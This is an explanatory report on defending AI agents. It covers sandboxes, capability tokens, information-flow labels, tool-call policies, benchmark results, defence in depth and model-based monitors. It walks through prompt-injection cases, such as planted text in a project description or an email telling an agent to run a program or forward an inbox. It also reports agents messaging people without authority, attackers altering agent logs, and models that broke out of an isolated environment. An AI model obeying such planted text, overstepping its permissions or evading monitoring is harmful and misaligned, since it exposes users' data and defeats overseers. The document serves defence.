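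*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter and looser settings for the company's own staff. Administrators allow some sites and block others, and Codex needs approval to reach any unfamiliar site. Some common commands, such as those that only display information, may run outside the sandbox without asking for approval. A second AI model reviews many of the requests to go outside the sandbox and approves the low-risk ones. This reduces approval fatigue, but it makes some exceptions depend on a model's judgement, which the sandbox doesn't otherwise rely on.

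### Limits that change during a task

Codex's two phases are fixed in advance, but Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that mix installation, testing and other steps in an unplanned order. If one set of limits covers both installation and testing, the tests get network access that only the installation needs.

Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that the designers can set in advance, such as which folders a program may write in. When a decision depends on what the program is doing, such as which address it is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor program outside the sandbox decides. The software that runs the agent can use these pauses to change the limits, for example by removing network access for the rest of the run once the tests start. This works much like Schneider's "no sending after reading" monitor, with the start of the tests as the event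 that changes the state.

A hostile program might try to change its request after the supervisor has checked it but before the kernel carries it out. For network connections, the supervisor prevents this by copying the request, checking the copy and opening the connection itself. Wang and Zheng also warn that recognising a command by its name doesn't create a secure boundary, because hostile code can use another name. If a malicious package runs code during installation, the network will still be open, and only the limits on files will protect the developer's keys.

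Sandlock can also run each stage of a task in a separate sandbox to defend against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when an agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. Wang and Zheng note that a single sandbox can't solve this problem if the job needs all three. With separate sandboxes, one program without network access could read a confidential file and pass a result to another program that has network access but can't open the file. Sandlock controls what each stage can reach but not what it passes on, so a hijacked first stage could put the confidential text in its result. The developer also has to divide the job in a way that still gets it done.

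Sandlock can record everything a program writes to files and let the user keep or discard the changes afterwards, but it can't undo a message that the program has already sent.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including attempts to read a forbidden file and to contact a forbidden address, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. These checks show that the rules work as intended, but they didn't include a determined attempt to escape. Sandlock also depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw. Wang and Zheng recommend using a small virtual machine instead when hostile customers share a machine.

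### Accounts the user has connected

A personal assistant may be able to do much of its damage outside the computer that runs it, through the user's email, calendar and payment accounts. A sandbox lets through a message sent from the user's own account because it is a legitimate request to an allowed destination. Critics of sandboxing argue that most of the harm to users will come through such accounts. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a 2026 conference paper, describes tests of the personal agent OpenClaw with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, because evaluations in a sandbox miss this kind of exposure. Anthropic accepts the limit too. Its engineers write that Cowork can reach only the selected folder "until the user adds connectors".

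Experiments by Pirch and colleagues support the objection. They tried five attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as stealing stored credentials or rewriting the agent's own program, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Against three similar agents that used sandboxing, 13 of the 15 attacks failed, and the researchers attributed the other two to minor mistakes. But all four agents messaged people they had no authority to contact. One was NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic.

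These results show which attacks are possible, not how often they hurt anyone, so they can't establish that connected accounts cause most of the harm. They also show that a sandbox still helps someone who has connected an account. None of the three sandboxed agents revealed its stored credentials, so an attacker who hijacked one could have used only the accounts the agent was already using. Without a sandbox, the attacker might also have taken the passwords for everything else on the machine.

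A network filter can limit what an agent does with a connected account if it checks more than each request's destination. Sandlock can distinguish a request that reads data from one that changes it, so a user could let an agent read email without letting it send any. That restriction doesn't help if the agent's job is to answer email. Codex asks for approval before a connector takes an action that the connector's author has labelled destructive, which works only if the label is correct. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, tells OpenClaw's users to set controls outside the agent, for instance by using the messaging service's settings to restrict who can message the agent. Such controls depend on how finely each service divides its permissions.

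### What isolation hides

Companies often install security software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. The virtual machine that limits the agent's access to the rest of the computer also hides what the agent does from the security software, which detects only a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but its engineers admit that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

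An agent's logs can also provide context that security software can't, so OpenAI's security team uses Codex's logs alongside its ordinary alerts. An alert might show that a program tried to contact an unusual address, while the logs show what the user asked for, which actions someone approved and what the network filter blocked. This helps the team distinguish an attack from a harmless mistake. Companies that use Codex must turn on log export, which is off by default.

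An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own records. Pirch and colleagues found that an attacker could alter the log files of three of their four agents, including NemoClaw. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep a record that the agent can't reach, though it may record only the destination of encrypted traffic. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), security engineer Ashley Kingscote expects a collection of security systems to replace single sandboxes, with the main difficulty being to process millions of warning signs in real time. He thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine, but not for tests of a model's hacking skills.

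Even a complete log may come too late to stop an attack. Anthropic's engineers point out that when planted text makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log records only a successful, authorised request. They therefore prefer to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, though this slows the agent down and will miss some attacks.

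## How can permissions be granted so that a misled agent cannot misuse them?

An agent that answers a user's email needs permission to send from the user's account, and a sandbox has to let those messages through. Anyone who misleads the agent can then use that permission. Researchers have tried to prevent this by tying each permission to a particular task, the origin of the data involved, or the period when the agent needs it.

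### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A company that sold computer time let its customers use a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

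The access controls worked as designed. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. But the compiler was using the company's authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging file, and a file name doesn't show whose authority applies.

An agent that reads email has the same weakness, because it acts with the user's authority on text that anyone can send. A stranger who wants the user's invoices can't open the mailbox, but can email the agent an instruction to forward them. If the agent complies, the mail server receives an authorised request from the right account. One of the main attacker goals listed in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is to use an agent's privileges for something the attacker couldn't do directly. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a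 coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. A sentence in the project's description tells AI readers to download and run a program, which the assistant can do because it has access to a command line.

Hardy's customer could mislead the compiler only through a file name, but any sentence a model reads might work as a command, because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

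### Tokens instead of general rights

Capability-based security removes the compiler's ambiguity. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and Mark Miller developed it in his 2006 doctoral thesis. In a capability system, a program can use only the resources for which it holds capability tokens, so it has no general rights that it can apply to any name it receives. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a token as an ordinary value in a program, for example an open file.

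Under this scheme, Hardy's customer would have given the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The customer would have had no token for the billing file to pass on. A program that holds a token can also make a narrower one for a helper. For example, a user with full rights to a folder could give an agent a token that only allows it to read one file in that folder.

Tokens help only if they are narrow, and PocketOS's token was not. A token to send email from an account, for instance, lets an agent write to anybody. Someone can issue a token for a single recipient only if they know the recipient in advance, and the address is often in a text that the agent hasn't read yet.

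### One request, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) for such cases. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", although its capabilities are labels on data rather than tokens. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how the parts work together.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the report to the address in Bob's note". A trusted model, the planner, receives this request but not the note. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

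```
note    = find_note("Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which email address is in this note?", note)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A program called an interpreter carries out the plan. It fetches the note and passes it to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer under the name "address" without showing it to the planner, and then fetches the report.

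The interpreter also labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. The address's label shows that it came from Bob's note. The report's label might list the user, Bob and a colleague named Carol as permitted readers.

Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short program that examines the tool, the values and their labels and then allows or denies the call. A suitable policy here would allow the email only if the recipient may read the report. Bob may, so the email goes out. If an attacker has edited the note, the outcome depends on the edit:

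| What the attacker puts in the note | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox | The reader may try to obey, but it has no tools, and no step of the plan forwards the mailbox |
| The attacker's own address | The policy blocks the email, because the attacker may not read the report |
| Carol's address in place of Bob's | The policy allows the email, because Carol may read the report, and it goes to the wrong person |
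| No address | The reader finds nothing to return, and the job remains undone |

### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly, text in the note can't add a step to the plan, and no tool call that violates the policy can run. Both guarantees hold even if the model reading the note is manipulated, so they don't depend on how often models fail.

The attacker can still supply false values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that these values can also affect which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. If the planner writes "if the note is marked urgent, send the report now, otherwise wait for the final version", an attacker who can edit the note can choose which version is sent.

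Much therefore depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, includes a CaMeL-style example in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The example's policy requires the subject and body to be trusted but accepts an untrusted address. This prevents an outsider from writing messages in the user's name, but on its own it would let the attacker in the example above receive the report.

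*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trusted and the policies are correct, and that data can still leak through side channels and combinations of permitted flows. The request could not be trusted in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, where an employee unknowingly started the agent with an attacker's prompt. CaMeL's planner would have planned the transfer as if the user wanted it. A policy listing who may read the credentials would still have blocked the transfer, but a policy that permits whatever the user requests would not.

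*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL complements a sandbox because it can check where the contents of each outgoing message came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's restricted Python for keeping some of the language's hard-to-analyse features, and recommends a small language designed for security instead.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, from Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how the labels combine. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If the agent derives $z$ from two documents $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read the result:

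$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann, Bob and Carol can read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

The agent's conversation has a label too. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the system treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the main difference from CaMeL is that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that the agent finds along the way. The FIDES planner may open a variable and read it, but then loses much of its freedom to act.

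FIDES also lets the planner learn a little from a text without reading all of it. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. An isolated reader can answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a single bit can't hold an instruction. The reader then extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner. The attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but couldn't use the email to start a payment.

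Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data to people who aren't allowed to read it, but it doesn't block indirect flows. For example, if the agent visits a certain website only when a confidential salary exceeds £50,000, the site's owner could infer from a visit that the salary is above that amount. To exclude such leaks, the designers would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Lampson met the same difficulty with confined programs.

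### Rules about tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, rather than labeling data. It blocks any call that no rule permits. A second model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent works.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for Alice's email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service, so the second model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent finishes the summary.

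The model that updates the rules also reads untrusted text, and an attacker might persuade it to allow more. Progent therefore compares every new policy $P'$ with the old policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that proves logical statements, checks whether a proposed rule change would permit any new call, covering every possible argument. If it would, the change needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could loosen Progent's rules during an update, but it appears to describe an earlier version. The solver prevents such loosening without approval, though a careless approver could still allow it.

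Progent would handle Bob's note less well than CaMeL. The first rules might let the agent send the report to any address, because the request doesn't give one. After reading the note, the second model would narrow the rule to the address it found, even if an attacker had put it there. Nobody would have to approve the change, because it removes permissions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to favour one seller's product.

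### Design patterns and rules of thumb

A company can often avoid the problem by choosing a simpler agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six designs, all intended to prevent untrusted text from triggering a consequential action after a model has read it. In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, an isolated model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether an invoice is overdue. CaMeL combines this isolated reader with another of the six designs, in which the plan is written as code.

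Two rules of thumb need no special software. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warned in 2025 of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak the data if someone hijacks it. Under Meta's slightly broader "Rule of Two", from later that year, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the following: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the designers should find another reliable check.

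The request about Bob's note involves all three. Meta's rule would require supervision even when the address is right and Bob is allowed to read the report. CaMeL can allow that email because it checks the particular report and recipient, but somebody has to install it and write the policies. A product manager can apply the Rule of Two in a few minutes, and should repeat the check whenever a user can connect another account.

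An agent with only two of the three capabilities can still do harm. For example, an agent without access to private data might read comments from strangers and edit a company's public web page. It would pass Willison's rule, yet a hostile comment might make it deface the page. Meta's rule covers this agent only if the company counts the web page as a sensitive system.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, and they paired each task with every attack in the same environment. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, they obtained these results:

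| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, no variables | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In runs without attacks, the agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments with no defence, 42% with policy checks alone and 50% with all of FIDES. Hiding untrusted text thus recovered only part of the loss caused by the checks. A stronger model recovered more on travel tasks, where the agent with FIDES completed 68% using OpenAI's o1 and 41% using GPT-4o.

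The zeros depend on the researchers' labels, which marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks use, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. AgentDojo also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers discounted them after reviewing them by hand.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The 1.0% was measured in a deliberately lax setting in which the system approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which resists such attacks better without Progent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded,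 mostly through tools whose names and descriptions resembled those the task needed.

Zhao and colleagues reproduce results for CaMeL. None of 949 attacks succeeded when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. Task completion depended heavily on the model. On travel tasks, CaMeL completed 74.3% with o4-mini but 1.4% with Gemini. A defence that requires the model to write a complete plan in advance can remain secure but complete almost no tasks if the model writes such plans badly.

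All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones fall for planted instructions less often, so the undefended rates would probably be lower today. The attacks also used fixed wording. This matters little for a check that code enforces regardless of wording, but a model writes Progent's rules, so attackers who adapt might succeed against it more often than the reported 1.0%.

### Permissions that end with their subtask

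A permission that was appropriate when granted can become dangerous later. If an agent can still edit a file after finishing its work there, a planted instruction that it reads afterwards can lead it to misuse that access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws such permissions.

The main example of PORTICO's use is a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change into a second. A contract, written in advance, gives the agent access to the first file and its test, and lists the second file as available on request. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues temporary tokens for it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the tokens and removes them from the options it shows the agent. The agent may remember the file's name, but needs a new token to open it. It can't keep or extend its access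 by claiming that the work is unfinished, because PORTICO relies only on events outside the agent's control, such as the results of tests that the monitor ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issues the same tokens at the same moments but never cancels them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after finishing with it. PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version allowed it every time. He then gave a live model planted instructions to reuse old tokens to change files, alter version-control records or contact outside computers. All six attempts failed under PORTICO and succeeded under the other version. He presents these as targeted tests of the mechanism, not estimates of how often attackers would exploit old permissions. In his main test on 14 tasks from real software projects, no agent did anything forbidden, even with full access.

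PORTICO also prevented some legitimate work. In controlled coding tasks, an agent with a fixed allowlist succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 87% under PORTICO. When the agent couldn't request anything beyond its initial permissions, it succeeded in 21%, so temporary grants recovered most of the loss. In tests on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs and the version with permanent grants completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

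### Checking a program before it runs

In LACUNA, the agent writes each action as a small program in Scala, and a compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, whereas Schneider's monitors check a program as it runs.

In one example, an account holds 100, and the agent has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes a program that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. An ordinary interpreter might subtract the 50 before reaching the error, and a second attempt would then subtract another 50. LACUNA rejects the program, leaves the balance at 100 and sends the compiler's error message to the model, which tries again.

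An optional extension tracks capability tokens. A program can use a file or network connection only if the surrounding code has given it a token for it. If a task gets a token for reading a file but none for the network, the compiler rejects any program that tries to send the file's contents over the network. It also rejects a program that returns a function for reading the file later, because the token would outlast the part of the code that granted it. This prevents one kind of lingering permission without the need to revoke it.

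A program can bypass the tokens by using Scala's features for looking up code by name or starting outside programs, so Zhao and colleagues advise using a mode that forbids these features. A program can also pass every check and still do the wrong thing. On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini. This is consistent with the researchers' warning that an attacker can still misuse whatever permissions the task needs.

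LACUNA's abstract calls its success on a customer-service benchmark "on par" with an ordinary agent's. That is generous, because LACUNA solved 76.0% of the tasks and the ordinary agent solved 90.0% with the same DeepSeek model. A weaker Gemini model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. In the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the Gemini model's programs.

### Policies, open-ended tasks and questions

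Each of these systems needs someone to describe what the agent may do. CaMeL needs policies for its tools, FIDES needs labels for the data, and PORTICO needs a contract for each task. If a contract is too narrow, the agent can't finish, and if it is too broad, PORTICO will permit the wrong actions. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. Progent avoids this work by having a model write the rules, but the result is less certain.

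Planning in advance works badly when the agent's instructions are in the data it has to read. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on something the agent must read first. They do in 5% of the workspace tasks, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the agent from making the payment once it has read the file. A forged bill can look exactly like a real one, so someone who knows whether the company owes the money has to decide whether to pay. The researchers therefore regard most of these failures as intended.

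Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair. Earlier studies measured how many tasks a defended agent completes without human help, and compared that with the number completed by an undefended agent that may do anything. By this measure, defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. But companies often require approval for an undefended agent's consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals needed for completed tasks. Basic label tracking cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion, because the system had to request approval only for actions it couldn't show to be safe.

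They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid actions that would need approval. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval. One of its methods is to ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user answers one question instead of ten.

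That question is harder to answer well, because the user has to judge everything in the email, including any planted instruction, and a careless "yes" lets the agent treat all of it as trusted. Ten separate questions would at least show the user each action, though a tired user might not look closely at the later ones. The experiments don't show which approach is safer, because they contained no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. Progent's users would face fewer interruptions, since only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. But those changes give the agent new powers, so a user who approves them out of habit loses most of the protection that the solver provides.

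## How much safety do several layers add?

A well-trained model, a sandbox and a policy on tool calls each stop some attacks that the others would let through, so a company may want all three. How much safety they add together depends on whether they tend to fail in the same cases. Nuclear engineers have studied such shared failures for decades.

### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers adopted defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, 2017). They put several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The barriers also needed protection, so engineers added levels of equipment and procedures, as an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The original three levels were cautious design, systems that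 correct abnormal operation, and safety equipment for accidents.

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, engineers began to plan for accidents worse than those they had designed for. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to emergency planning outside the plant. The scheme grew to five levels. The last column below applies them to the agent that tidies a company's files.

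| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Main means | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | A model that rarely picks the wrong file |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance | A monitor that pauses the agent after an unusual run of deletions |
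| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Safety equipment and accident procedures | An operating system that blocks access outside one folder |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management | Staff who cancel the agent's credentials |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant | A backup elsewhere, and a warning to affected customers |

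The IAEA gives priority to preventing failures, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state. Nuclear engineers prevent failures by building wide margins into processes they understand. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so the IAEA's priority is weak support for improving an AI model first.

The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth, and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one weakness or event defeats several levels at once. Veneau and colleagues, who work for the French power company EDF, conclude that Fukushima confirmed the merits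 of defence in depth. The accident is at least as good evidence that extra levels help little when the same flood can reach them.

Safety layers can't always be made independent. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly broke, the later layers might not cope, so engineers choose its materials carefully, inspect it regularly and build in extra margin. A flaw in a hypervisor poses a similar problem when the sandbox and the program that monitors it both run on that hypervisor.

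### The arithmetic of layers

The British psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes open briefly when somebody makes a mistake, while others have been there for years because of a designer's or manager's decision.

Suppose an agent's actions pass through three layers, and each layer misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is

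$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that in 2% of cases one shared weakness defeats all three. For example, all three might rely on the same record of what the agent is doing, and the record might sometimes be wrong. Each layer still misses one in ten overall, so in the other 98% of cases each has a lower miss rate, $q$:

$$0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.082$$

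If the layers fail independently in those other cases, the joint rate is

$$0.02 + 0.98q^3 \approx 0.0205$$

About 2.05% of dangerous actions now get past all three layers, roughly twenty times as many as before. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the increase, because each still misses one in ten.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers with the shared weakness | 2.05% |
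| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Three layers, with the shared weakness cut from 2% of cases to 1% | 1.07% |
| Three layers, one of which also misses one in ten but lacks the shared weakness | 0.27% |

Adding the fourth layer here prevents almost no additional failures, while replacing one layer with a different kind that is no better on its own removes nearly nine tenths of the failures.

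A company can look for shared weaknesses by collecting the cases that got past one layer and trying them on the next. If the layers were independent, each later layer would miss 10% of the cases that got past the earlier ones. In the example with the shared weakness, the second layer would miss 27% of the first layer's misses, and the third would miss 77% of the cases that got past both. A few dozen such cases would be enough to reveal a difference that large.

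### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having separate programmers write the same program, so that if one version gave a wrong answer, the others would outvote it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

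Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

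Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened about 125 times. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. Several programmers had mishandled the same special cases in the geometry, though they hadn't copied from one another.

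The experiment shows that engineers can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together, even when different people wrote them. A vote among three versions would still correct many single errors. The tenfold gap may not carry over to other software, because the programmers were students and the problem was unusual.

### A simple layer that may be perfect

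Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplication is legitimate. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) describes a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail.

An accident requires both channels to fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

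$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is imperfect})$$

The multiplication is valid because whether B contains a fault was settled when it was installed and doesn't depend on the next demand. A difficult demand might make both channels fail, but it can't put a fault into B. The formula conservatively treats a faulty B as failing whenever A does, so engineers don't need to know how often the two channels fail together.

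If channel A fails once in a thousand demands, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that channel B has a fault, the chance of an accident on a demand is at most one in 100,000. If both channels were complex and each failed once in a thousand demands, the only safe bound would be one in a thousand, because they might fail on the same demands.

This result is a strong argument for simple guards. Engineers can reasonably be 99% sure that a guard is perfect only if it is small enough to analyse completely, like the one that stops a vehicle before a wall. A large neural network almost certainly has some fault, so if channel B is a network, the second factor is close to 1 and adding the network barely lowers the calculated risk. The network may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to show that by measuring the two channels together.

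A simple guard also remains useful under attack. If attackers can make the model fail whenever they like, A's failure probability is 1 and the bound is 1%, the chance that the guard has a fault. This 1% is a judgement about one design, not a rate per attack. A perfect guard stops every attack, but an attacker who finds a fault can use it repeatedly.

The guard must be perfect at preventing the accident, not just at following its specification. A guard set for dry roads may match its specification exactly and still let the vehicle hit the wall in the rain. Engineers' confidence in both channels may also rest on the same mistaken assumption. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding the probability of such a mistake to the product. If engineers put that probability at 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.001% to about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times higher. Littlewood and Rushby also count the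 accidents that a guard causes by stepping in when it shouldn't, which matters in an aircraft that can't safely shut down.

### When one model checks another

The cheapest extra layer for an AI agent is often a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. Because models have learned from much of the same text, the two may share blind spots, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

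Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a checker from another company only partly reduces the risk that it will repeat the mistakes of the model it checks.

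Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. Neither experiment measured how often a model overlooks a dangerous action by another model, so the figures don't show how much protection is lost when a checker makes similar mistakes.

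To estimate how much safety a checker adds, developers need to test it on the agent's actual mistakes. Anthropic did this for Claude Code's auto mode and found that it catches about 83% of overeager actions. If the agent oversteps once in a thousand actions, about 0.17 oversteps per thousand actions get through. This estimate allows for correlated errors between the agent and the checker, because the 83% was measured on cases where the agent had already gone wrong. But it assumes that future mistakes will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can look for text that misleads both models.

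Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based guards to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. The second requirement is hard to meet, because a company with a much more reliable model would probably use it for the job itself. But checking a job can be easier than doing it. A small model may be able to spot an email addressed to a stranger even if it couldn't write the email. Where a guard needs AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a simpler guard around it, and if necessary another around that, until the last one is conventional software that engineers can verify.

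### OpenAI's four layers

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company protects its most advanced models from training to release. The company strengthened its requirements after its models broke out of an isolated environment in July. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the four layers:

- Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend.
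- Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene.

If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages:

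| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | With OpenAI's staff, outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it trains these models without an internet connection, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. Research also involves many actions that nobody reviews individually, and sometimes far more agents than a product would use. OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem.

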